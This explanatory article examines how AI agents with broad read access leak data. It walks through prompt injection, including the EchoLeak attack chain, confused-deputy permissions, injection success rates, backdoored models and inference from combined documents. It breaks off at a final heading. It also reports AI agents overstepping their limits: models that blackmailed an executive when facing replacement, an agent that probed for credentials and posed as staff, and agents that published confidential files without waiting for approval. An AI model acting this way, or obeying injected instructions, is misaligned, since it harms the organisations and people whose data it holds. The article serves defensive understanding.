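# How AI agents with broad read access can leak sensitive data, even without an internet connection

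## What an AI agent with read access is, and why it is compared to an insider

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as file search, mail or a database, and acting on the results. Companies and public bodies connect agents to their internal records so that staff can ask for a summary or a draft reply without searching for the documents themselves. To do this, the agent needs read access, often to a large part of the organisation's records. This access creates a security problem because the agent can put sensitive facts into an answer, a file or a message that reaches someone who should not have them. Many of the ways this can happen do not involve the internet, so an organisation can have this problem even on a network with no outside connection.

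### How an agent reads and answers

The language model inside an agent only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file itself. A program around the model, called the harness, does that. In each round, the harness gives the model its context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output: the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and any text added in earlier steps. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and starts another round. This loop is the core of an agent, though guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also lists memory and planning as parts.

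Retrieval is the step that finds documents relevant to a request and places them in the context. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft that does this on top of a company's existing search engine. Its search tool takes up to five phrasings of a query and returns up to ten results for each, with titles and short extracts. A second tool looks for keywords inside one document, and a third opens a document, up to 1,800 lines at a time. When the context fills up, the model condenses its notes and the harness discards the documents the model no longer needs. The loop ends when the model answers, and if it hasn't answered after 15 rounds, the harness forces it to.

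Suppose an employee asks such an agent to summarise the status of project X. The model searches for the project's name, its old code name and a few likely phrases, and gets back up to fifty extracts. They include the latest status report, the minutes of a meeting that covered project X and eight other items, a draft contract with a supplier, and a mail thread in which a manager explains that the lead engineer is on sick leave. The model opens the report, the minutes and the mail thread. Each can add about 11,000 tokens to the context (tokens are the word fragments that models process; a thousand of them make roughly 750 English words). The agent then answers, in perhaps 200 tokens, that the project is two weeks late and testing starts on Monday. By then the context may hold more than a hundred times that much text, including the engineer's illness and the other eight agenda items. Nothing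 has gone wrong so far, since the agent had to open the minutes to find out what was in them.

The measured figures are of the same order. Suresh and colleagues' agent used an average of 52,300 tokens per question on a set of hard questions over long web pages, and 114,800 on questions about company financial filings. These figures include the model's own reasoning as well as the documents. A version limited to a single search used 20,400 tokens on the web pages but scored 8.4% at ranking the right document first, compared with 49.6% for the full agent. The extra reading is a large part of what makes the agent useful, so organisations have a reason to allow it.

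Some of the surplus comes less from finding the answer than from moving data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that copies a sales meeting transcript from a file store into a customer record. In most agent software, every intermediate result passes through the model, so the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again. For a two-hour meeting, this can add 50,000 tokens, even though the task doesn't require the model to read the transcript.

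### Whose permissions the agent uses

Most organisations protect a document with an access control list, the list of people or groups allowed to read it. When an agent makes a tool call to read a document, the file store checks an account against that list. The agent's setup determines which account is checked.

An agent often uses the user's own account. According to Microsoft, when a user types a request into its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant looks up related mail, chats and documents and sends them to the model with the request. Microsoft says Copilot can never fetch anything the signed-in user could not open. Other agents have their own account, usually called a service account. In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, an "unattended" agent reads whatever its own role permits, with no human user involved. This suits an agent that compiles a report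 every night.

In Copilot Studio, employees can build agents with little programming. An agent's builder (the "maker") can connect it to a database with their own credentials, and everyone who uses the agent then reads the database with the maker's access. Microsoft warns that users might retrieve information that only the maker's account is allowed to see. Connectors use the end user's credentials by default, and the software warns makers who change this setting. Even so, Microsoft (2026) lists the use of maker credentials among ten common misconfigurations, partly because some tools have it switched on by default. Administrators can block it, but agents that run on a schedule then stop working because no user is there to sign in.

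### The comparison with an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", such as when an employee mistypes an address and sends a business document to a competitor. The definition doesn't require malice, but it does limit insiders to people, a limit that security practitioners have begun to drop. CISA's 2026 revision of its insider guide covers AI that outsiders use to deceive staff but not AI agents as insiders, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). In the same article, Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-software company SailPoint, argues that the category now includes AI agents and machine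 accounts. In this wider sense, an insider is a person or program that has legitimate access and harms the organisation by using it, intentionally or not.

An AI agent most resembles an insider in its credentials. DTEX, a company that specialises in insider risk, tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in a common corporate set-up. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reports that the agent could reach the user's mail, the company's shared documents, its customer data and any other file on the user's machine. Without exploiting a software flaw, DTEX used a single simple prompt to get the agent to summarise customer records into a draft email, and another to get it to archive selected files and transfer them.

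An agent also reads more widely and much faster than a person. An employee with permission to open thousands of documents has usually read only a small fraction of them. Suresh and colleagues' agent needed fewer than five tool calls per question, on average, to search a collection of about 5,650 long documents. A forgotten folder with careless permissions did little harm while nobody looked there, but an agent can find it when answering any question on the right subject.

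An access control list records who may open a file, but not whom they may tell about its contents. Employees use experience and tact to judge that. Researchers who test whether models can do the same mostly rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which people shared it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery order but not in a product-support request. *Capable but Careless* (2026) points out that classifying information only as secret or not secret cannot capture this, because the same item may be fine to share with the family group but not with a colleague.

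*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models share necessary information at work while withholding sensitive information. It simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent had to write to someone on a user's behalf, with no attacker involved. In the standard set-up, the material for each task contained four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get. Across nine models, the share of cases in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive fact ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is partly due to sharing less overall, as it passed on only 53% of the facts the recipient needed, while every other model passed on about 77% or more. The data are synthetic, another language model did the scoring, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current agents may well differ. The models generally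 disclosed less to outsiders than to colleagues, which suggests they had some sense of who may know what, but they did badly at finer judgements, such as whether a particular recipient should see a particular fact.

None of those disclosures needed a motive. A malicious employee usually has one, and CISA gives the examples of resentment over a missed promotion or a dismissal. Managers can sometimes notice that resentment in advance. An agent that puts the engineer's sick leave into a project summary does so to make the summary complete, so there is no grievance to notice.

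The comparison fails in several places, though. Many employees are careful because they could lose their job or be prosecuted. An agent faces no comparable consequences, and it can be hard to establish who is responsible for what it does. The Australian Signals Directorate notes in its guidance that identical prompts may lead to different actions, and that long chains of delegation between agents make it harder to tell which component caused an error. CyberScoop adds that an organisation that does not log prompts may never learn whether a leak came from the user's instructions or the agent's mistake. An agent is easier to control than an employee in one respect, because an administrator can restrict it to a single folder for a single task but cannot make an employee forget salary data they saw last year.

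The word "insider" also suggests disloyalty, and some authors use it in that sense. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent whose training has given it subtly wrong goals, without any outside adversary. That problem is separate, because an agent can leak data without having such goals. The agents in Fu and colleagues' tests did, and an agent misled by someone else can too.

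### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. An employee who finds a note in a project folder saying to send the folder to a stranger will normally think it odd and ask someone, but a language model receives the note as more text in its context, alongside the user's request. The term dates from 2022, and researchers have since used prompt injection to manipulate many working agents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs and receives one containing a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

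Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers learned to fix in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database would not run the rest as a command. David C argues that this isn't possible with language models, because a model predicts the next token from a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that process enforces a separation between instructions and data. He thinks the weakness may never go away entirely, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

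The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for the debugging notes, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the company lost its billing records.

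The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, which allowed it. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer what he calls capabilities. A capability both names a file and grants the right to use it, so a user can pass on to a program only the access that user already has.

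An agent that runs on its maker's credentials reproduces the Tymshare story almost exactly. Microsoft (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a help-desk agent that a support worker connects to a database of customer information and opens to the whole company. Suppose the connection uses the support worker's account, and someone from another department asks about a customer. The platform confirms that this person may use the agent, the database confirms that the support worker's account may read the table, and the chat system confirms that the agent may reply. All three checks are correct, but none of them tests whether the person asking may read the table, so that person receives a record that the database would not have shown them directly.

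Running the agent with the user's own permissions closes this gap but leaves another. Suppose that one of the documents retrieved for project X came from the supplier and contains text that the model treats as an instruction to copy the contract terms into a folder the supplier can open. The agent can do this because the employee is allowed to read the contract and write to that folder. The supplier, which lacks this authority, has used the employee's access to get the terms. Each permission check compares one account with one resource, and none of them tracks the contract terms from the first file to the second. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that access restrictions determine whether an agent obtains information, but not what happens to it afterwards. Tracking it is harder than in ordinary software, because a model mixes everything in its context when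 it produces an output.

Logs may not help much in detecting misuse either. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on, then uses the agent's broad privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection.

### Leaks and exfiltration

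The help-desk record went to a colleague and the contract terms to another company. Both are leaks, because a leak is information reaching any recipient not authorised to have it, inside or outside the organisation. Only the leak of the contract terms is exfiltration, which is a leak that carries information out of the organisation's control.

Leaks inside a company can do serious harm, for example when a salary list reaches the wrong department or a whistleblower's name reaches the person the complaint concerns. CISA lists unauthorised disclosure of information as a separate harm alongside espionage and sabotage, and does not require that the information leave the organisation. Agents may also be more prone to internal leaks than to external ones. Fu and colleagues tested five directions of communication, four of them within the company, and the models were generally less careful in those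 four than with outsiders.

Exfiltration requires a way out, such as a network request, an outgoing email or a drive that someone carries away. A leak requires only that a sensitive fact is in the agent's context and that someone without a right to it can read the output. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks, removes the network routes for exfiltration but neither condition for a leak. An agent behind an air gap still answers questions, writes to shared folders and sends internal mail, and the people who read its output are rarely all entitled to the same information.

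## How an agent is brought to disclose what it has read

An agent with broad read access takes sensitive facts into its context during ordinary work. Most of those facts go no further, but several things can lead the agent to pass one to the wrong person. An outsider may hide an instruction in a document or message that the agent reads. A staff member with little access may ask the agent for the information. Someone may have altered the model before the organisation installed it. The agent may also misjudge what belongs in its output without anyone interfering. The first three routes require very different things of the person behind them, and a defence against one route may not stop the others.

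### Instructions hidden in a document or message

An attacker who uses prompt injection only needs a way to place text where the agent will read it, not an account or password. If the agent reads email, an employee's email address is enough. For the attack to work, the agent then has to retrieve the text while handling something sensitive, the model has to follow it, and the output has to reach a place where the attacker can collect it. The attacker doesn't control these steps.

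EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved all of this. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which worked because three assumptions about Copilot were wrong.

One assumption was that Copilot could safely read mail from strangers. Anyone can email an employee, and Copilot could retrieve that email like any other item when answering a question. Microsoft had a filter to catch injected instructions, but the researchers' message got past it. Copilot's context could then contain an outsider's text alongside the company's own documents.

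Microsoft had also assumed that whatever Copilot retrieved for an employee would serve only that employee. Only signed-in staff can question Copilot, so the attacker relied on an employee eventually asking about a project. Copilot would then gather the files and messages that the employee was allowed to read. The permission checks at this stage worked as intended, but the attacker's text now influenced what the model did with the results.

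The last assumption to fail was that an answer on an employee's screen would stay there. Copilot could not send email by itself, but displaying its answer could make the employee's software send a network request that carried the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft's restrictions on such requests also failed. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click on anything.

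The attack needed all three failures. If the outbound path had been closed, the same email would have produced an odd-looking answer that only the employee could see. This matters for defence because an organisation has more control over what its software may connect to than over how a language model interprets an email.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, largely because it did not count effects beyond the flawed component. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers, before Aim Security published the details on 11 June. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused exfiltration from an AI system in commercial use. Researchers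 carried out that attack, which is good evidence that it was possible but does not show how often criminals manage something similar.

### How often injection succeeds, and what repetition does

Developers now publish how often injection works on their models, and the rates have fallen a long way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack got through that model's safeguards 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, did better than its competitors, some of which had rates as high as 92%.

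The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5, a model from mid-2026, in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, two other Anthropic models. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios with agents that operate a web browser. Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model shows it doing about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test reported.

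OpenAI similarly describes GPT-6 Astra, also released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on the earlier model rarely worked when they came directly through the chat, but worked more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. An agent that reads an organisation's files and mail takes in most of its text in the second way.

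The agent's environment also greatly affects how often an attack succeeds. VentureBeat compared two sets of results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the latter rate to 57.1%. A single success rate for the model can therefore mislead an organisation whose set-up is more like the second case than the first.

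Seeing no successes in those 129 browser tests does not show that the true success rate is zero. If the rate in similar scenarios were 2.3%, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies here.

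Even an accurate low rate can add up, because an attacker may try many times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the outcome of another. The chance that a given attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

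Under this assumption, the 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts corresponds to a p of about 0.135% per attempt, or roughly one in 740. If an attacker writes to 1,000 employees whose agents all read their mail, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (0.99865)^1000, or about 74%.

That figure is probably too high, because real attempts are not independent. For Opus 4.5, where one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts add little in scenarios where an attack almost never works.

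Dependence between attempts can also make things worse for an organisation. If all 1,000 agents run the same model with the same settings, a message that works on one will probably work on many of them. The expected number of successes is still a little over one, but a leak is now less likely and much larger if it happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the general point that it is wrong to treat identical agents' failures as independent when they all share a weakness. The formula also leaves out the fact that attackers learn from their failures.

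The benchmarks may overstate the everyday danger, because they use strong attacks while most malicious mail is presumably cruder. Also, a model that follows a planted instruction has leaked nothing until its output reaches the attacker. Still, the developers do not treat the problem as solved. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes that test AI co-wrote a report on a large public competition in attacking agents through instructions planted in outside material (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

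### A person with little access who simply asks

Asking an agent for sensitive data takes almost no skill, while prompt injection takes some. The person asking needs permission to use the agent, and the agent has to run on an account that can read more than they can. They don't need a separate way to get the data out, since the agent's answer gives it to them.

Bloomberg Law (2026) describes a hypothetical company that introduces an internal AI tool after rejecting proposals to limit the data it takes in and the databases it can reach. A week later, an intern claims to be a board member and asks the tool about strategic priorities, including acquisition targets. The tool returns discussion points and a list of targets from the minutes of earlier board meetings.

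The model could not check the intern's claim, but the company's sign-in system had a record of who the intern was. Running the agent under the intern's own account would have prevented most leaks of this kind, provided the account's permissions were correct. The same is true of the help-desk agent that ran on its maker's credentials. This measure did not stop EchoLeak, where Copilot already used the employee's own permissions.

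Relying on the model to refuse improper requests seems a weak safeguard. A board member preparing for a meeting might ask the intern's question in exactly the same words, so the wording doesn't show that the intern's request is improper. Other requests for data can pass as ordinary collaboration between colleagues. Newer models don't always refuse more often, either. In tests of coding and computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it compared. Those requests were openly harmful, unlike the intern's. Freestone (2026), in *'Agents of Chaos'*, reports on a separate study in which agents leaked data and were easy to manipulate.

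People who mean no harm can also cause a leak this way. An employee who asks an agent what the company plans for their department may not know that the answer comes from a document they should not see.

### A model altered before installation

An attacker can compromise an agent long before it reads its first document. To do so, they must alter a model, or a component that comes with it, and get an organisation to install the result. Usually they train in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The model otherwise works normally, so its users have no reason to suspect it.

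*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) demonstrated a backdoor attack called BACK-REVEAL. In tests on synthetic data, the backdoor activated more than 94% of the time when the trigger was present. The agent then looked up stored details about its user and sent them to an outside server. It can only send them if it has an outbound path.

The 94% figure comes from a backdoor that its makers built and tested, and does not measure how many models in circulation have one. Matsuoka analyses a scenario in which a dormant rule in a widely used agent is later triggered and does damage across many systems at once. He reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found experiments demonstrating each step, but no documented case of the complete chain. He concludes that the scenario is technically credible, but does not predict that it will happen.

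The possibility of a backdoor is hard to dismiss because many people handle a model before it reaches its users. The original developer could add one, and so could anyone who retrains the model for a particular profession, merges it with another model, compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, or breaks into the service that distributes the files. Matsuoka stresses that a model's country of origin is no guide to whether it has been altered.

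Testing before installation is of limited help. A trigger can be a combination of ordinary words, a date, the name of a tool or something that builds up over several exchanges, and there are far too many possibilities to try them all. A model that behaves well in a chat window may also behave differently once a harness gives it tools and memory.

The components around the model carry a similar risk, and some work without any change to the model. According to 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), the security company OX Security examined more than 540,000 pieces of software and add-ons for AI agents. Among the packages of agent "skills" that it flagged as suspicious, 44% told the agent to send data to the outside. This figure covers only the flagged packages, so it is a poor guide to the typical add-on, but it shows that people already distribute components that turn an agent's legitimate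 read access against its owner.

Sites with no network connection are also exposed to backdoored models. Very few train their own large models, so they install one made elsewhere, often an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). They bring it in on a drive, along with any changes others have made to it. Matsuoka notes that a model on an isolated network has no means of its own to "phone home". Isolation therefore defeats BACK-REVEAL, which depends on reaching an outside server, but it does not remove a backdoor. An altered model could still put confidential facts into answers or shared files that someone else on the site can read.

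### Misjudgement with no attacker

The remaining route has no influencing party, so nobody needs anything, as the office tests by Fu and colleagues showed.

The best-known experiments on agents that leak without an outside attacker involve deliberate leaks rather than misjudgement. For *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025, researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them access to company mail. Some models blackmailed an executive or passed confidential documents to a competitor when they faced replacement or when their assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and knew of no such case in real use. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in that test.

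Newer agents can still go well beyond what they are authorised to do to finish a task. 商傳媒 describes a stress test by the American start-up Trajectory Labs in which an agent running on Gemini 4 Argon was looking for the answer to a mathematical problem that did not exist. Without being told to, the agent sent the systems of the research organisation Epoch AI more than 36,000 requests in three hours, probed for administrator credentials, and posed as a member of Epoch's staff.

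An agent can also disclose confidential data through ordinary misjudgement. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a test of five AI models on a routine marketing job, released by the data-security company Cyberhaven in November 2026. Each agent had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. It could read customer data and internal documents with relevant figures, including board papers marked as confidential. In 87 of 100 runs, confidential information ended up where the public could read it.

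商傳媒 lists the models as DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, and adds that they leaked confidential information even though the instructions explicitly asked for confidentiality. The three open-weight models disclosed something in 57 of their 60 runs, which leaves 30 of 40 for the other two. The researchers found that agents often recognised material as confidential while working on their reports and published information from it anyway, so in these runs failing to recognise secrets was less of a problem than failing to protect them.

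The test also measured whether asking the user for approval would help. This was not a strict control, because the simulated user told any agent that asked to use its own judgement. In 69 of the 87 runs with a disclosure, the agent had not raised the disclosed material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. An approval step does little good if the agent decides what to seek approval for and doesn't wait for the answer.

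The 87% figure comes from Cyberhaven, which sells data-security software and had launched a product for securing AI agents on 5 November, so it benefits from an alarming result. It did not include that product in the test, and the results don't show that the product would have prevented any disclosures. Software did most of the scoring. Human reviewers checked 29 of the runs, confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, and agreed with the software's classification in 26. The disclosures therefore look real, but they may not be typical, because all 100 runs used one simulated company and one task, which was to publish something. An agent that drafts internal notes has far fewer chances to make the same mistake.

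Agents have made similar mistakes outside the laboratory. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that coding agents posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots, including billing records, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The leaks affected more than 300 organisations. Most earlier research had concentrated on deliberate attacks, so government researchers at the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested agents for leaks during 12 ordinary tasks (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

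Better models may not solve this by themselves. LeadDev reports that in the workplace test by Fu and colleagues, more capable models leaked more and extra computation made the problem worse. Those were mostly older models, but Cyberhaven's results for much newer ones were also worrying. Repetition matters as much here as it does with injection, except that no attacker has to make the attempts. An agent that misjudges one task in a thousand and handles 500 tasks a day will, on average, disclose something it shouldn't every two days.

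In Cyberhaven's test, the open-weight models made entire confidential files public in 16 of their 57 disclosures. In the other 41, they worked facts from the files into new text, where software that looks for copies of a marked document would find little to match.

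## How separate documents combine into something more sensitive

The agents in Cyberhaven's test published facts that were already in the company's files. An agent can also disclose something that no file contains, by inferring it from several files that are each harmless alone. Combining separate items into a result more sensitive than any of them is called aggregation. Database designers and intelligence agencies dealt with it long before AI agents existed, and the difficulties they ran into still apply.

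### An old problem in databases and intelligence

Census agencies publish statistics about groups while keeping individual records private. Dorothy Denning and Jan Schlörer give an example of how such statistics can still reveal an individual's data. Suppose an engineering department has only one female professor, and it publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men. Anyone can subtract the men's total from the overall total to get her salary. If all twelve professors earn $1,800,000 and the eleven men earn $1,640,000, she earns $160,000. A rule against publishing totals for fewer than five people would not prevent this, because these totals cover twelve people and eleven. Denning and Schlörer call preventing such indirect disclosures the inference problem.

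Ordinary permissions don't stop users from inferring secret information from data they are allowed to read. *A systematic literature review of inference strategies* (Woodall and Brereton, 2010) catalogued 127 methods of doing this. The US National Computer Security Center had earlier devoted a volume of its guidance on secure databases to the subject, an *NCSC Technical Report* by Ashby, Jajodia and Smith.

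Intelligence agencies call the same idea the mosaic theory. In 1982 William Webster, then director of the FBI, described a test called Operation Mosaic. Judge Williams recounts in a 2019 appeals court opinion that the test concerned seemingly innocuous records the government had released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. Under this theory, the government should be able to withhold such records because an adversary could assemble them into something damaging. According to Just Security, the government has used this argument increasingly since the September 2001 attacks.

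David Pozen, then a law student, examined the theory in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, which the Yale Law Journal published in December 2005. He accepted that harmless items can become dangerous in combination, but objected in *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio interview from the same year, that the argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". It is also almost impossible to rebut, because the government only has to say that some unknown adversary might use the information in some unknown way. Pozen's main example is a case in which a court let the government close a whole category of deportation hearings without looking at what any particular hearing might reveal. At the time of the interview, only one person requesting records had ever defeated the argument in court. Jaffer (2010) similarly writes in *The Mosaic Theory*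 that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually use it to argue for something.

Almost any document could reveal something damaging when combined with others, so a company that restricted every such document would leave its agent with almost nothing to read.

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. Those standards require an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The order also forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, and says that information should stay unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to protect it. An official therefore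 has to know which relationship is sensitive and why, but this restrains officials only if somebody checks their reasoning.

The order is less helpful for noticing that a compilation is sensitive. People who summarise classified documents must carry the classification markings over to the new text, but unclassified documents have none. Someone has to recognise that the summary is sensitive, whether a person or an agent on a classified network writes it.

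### Three documents and an unannounced acquisition

Suppose a manufacturer is secretly negotiating to buy Lowmere Valves, one of its suppliers. Only the directors and a few advisers know. Three ordinary documents in the manufacturer's files relate to the deal without mentioning it, and most office staff can open all three.

| Document | Why many people can read it | What it contributes | Innocent explanation |
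|---|---|---|---|
| Travel calendar | Assistants use it to book rooms and cover absences | The finance director and chief lawyer visited Lowmere four times in six weeks | A contract renewal |
| Invoice | Department heads check it against their budgets | Accountants reviewed five years of a valve supplier's accounts and its pension debts | A check that the supplier is solvent |
| Staffing note | Managers use it to plan desks and payroll | 140 people will join the valve division on 1 March, keeping their existing contracts | Taking back outsourced work |

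The calendar names Lowmere but gives no reason for the visits. The invoice describes the sort of examination a buyer makes, without naming the supplier. The staffing note gives a date and shows that a whole workforce is moving. Someone who reads only the invoice and the note might suspect a takeover but wouldn't know which company was being bought. With only the calendar and the invoice, the most likely explanation might be that a nervous customer is checking on its supplier. All three together suggest that the company is buying Lowmere and expects to complete the deal around 1 March.

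Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that the company is buying Lowmere at 1 in 200, and each document is ten times as likely to exist if the purchase is real as if it isn't. If the innocent explanations are unrelated to each other, each document multiplies the odds by ten, by Bayes' rule. The odds start at 1 to 199. One document raises the probability to about 5%, two raise it to 33%, and all three raise it to 83%. The order in which the reader sees the documents doesn't affect the result, so it would be wrong to single out one of them as the document that gave the deal away.

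A purchasing manager asks the company's agent, which runs on her account, to help her prepare for the renewal of the Lowmere contract. The file store checks her account against the access control lists for the calendar, the invoice and the staffing note, and correctly grants access to each. The agent then advises her not to sign a long contract, because the company appears to be buying Lowmere.

This is good advice, but it also leaks a secret. None of the three checks could have prevented the leak, because each covered only one file and none of the files contained the secret. The agent's conclusion is a new sentence with no access control list of its own. Even a rule that every recipient must be cleared for every source would allow it, because the manager is cleared for all three.

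### Copying a secret and inferring one

An agent that mentions an engineer's sick leave in a project summary is repeating a secret that somebody had already written down in an email thread. The thread's owner could have restricted access to it, and an investigator can later trace the leak back to the thread, although this is harder if the agent reworded the secret.

An agent can infer a secret that isn't written down anywhere. The agent could have worked out the Lowmere deal even if the directors had only discussed it aloud. Restricting access to any board papers about the deal would not have prevented this, because the agent didn't need them.

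The remedies differ too. After a copied secret gets out, the company can tighten the permissions on one document. To stop an inference, it has to withhold at least one of the premises, and it can choose the one people will miss least. Replacing "Lowmere" with "external meeting" in the calendar would have removed the target's name from the only document that contained it, with little inconvenience to anyone. But someone who knew about the deal would have had to think of this before the agent answered.

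An inference can also be wrong. Perhaps the two executives really were visiting Lowmere about a contract, and the 140 people are coming from somewhere else. The purchasing manager would then base her decision on a false rumour that seems to come from the company's own records. A false inference that an employee is ill or looking for another job could harm that employee as much as a true one.

### What an agent changes

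A sharp employee with a free afternoon might also have discovered the Lowmere deal, but would have needed a suspicion to bring the three documents together. Usually nobody looks, because it takes too much effort and there is no reason to. A collection the size of the one that Suresh and colleagues' agent searched contains roughly 30 billion possible sets of three documents, and neither a person nor an agent would go through them all. The agent searches for "Lowmere" and "valves" because its task is about a valve contract, and the search places the relevant documents in the same context.

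The agent also reduces the three documents to a one-sentence conclusion. The documents might run to thirty pages, mostly about other people's trips and other suppliers' bills, but a reader can understand the conclusion without seeing them and forward it in a few seconds.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how cheap this kind of work has become with public information. They gave an agent the names and main affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists and had it build a profile of each. They gave human experts the same task.

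| | Facts found per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. It was slightly slower than the experts but found six times as many facts, about seven of which were false. A system prompt telling the models to refuse privacy-invading work had almost no effect.

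These totals include facts that someone had posted outright as well as facts the agent worked out, so they don't measure inference alone. The agent clearly made inferences in a second trial, which had 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. From one volunteer's posts, none of them sensitive alone, it deduced a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of income. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked by it. Across the group, participants confirmed 92% of the agent's findings about them.

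Both groups were small, and academics leave an unusual amount of information about themselves online. Chen and colleagues also tested only public sources, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a company's own files. Joining information might be easier there, because colleagues tend to use the same names for the same people and projects.

### How often agents disclose what they infer

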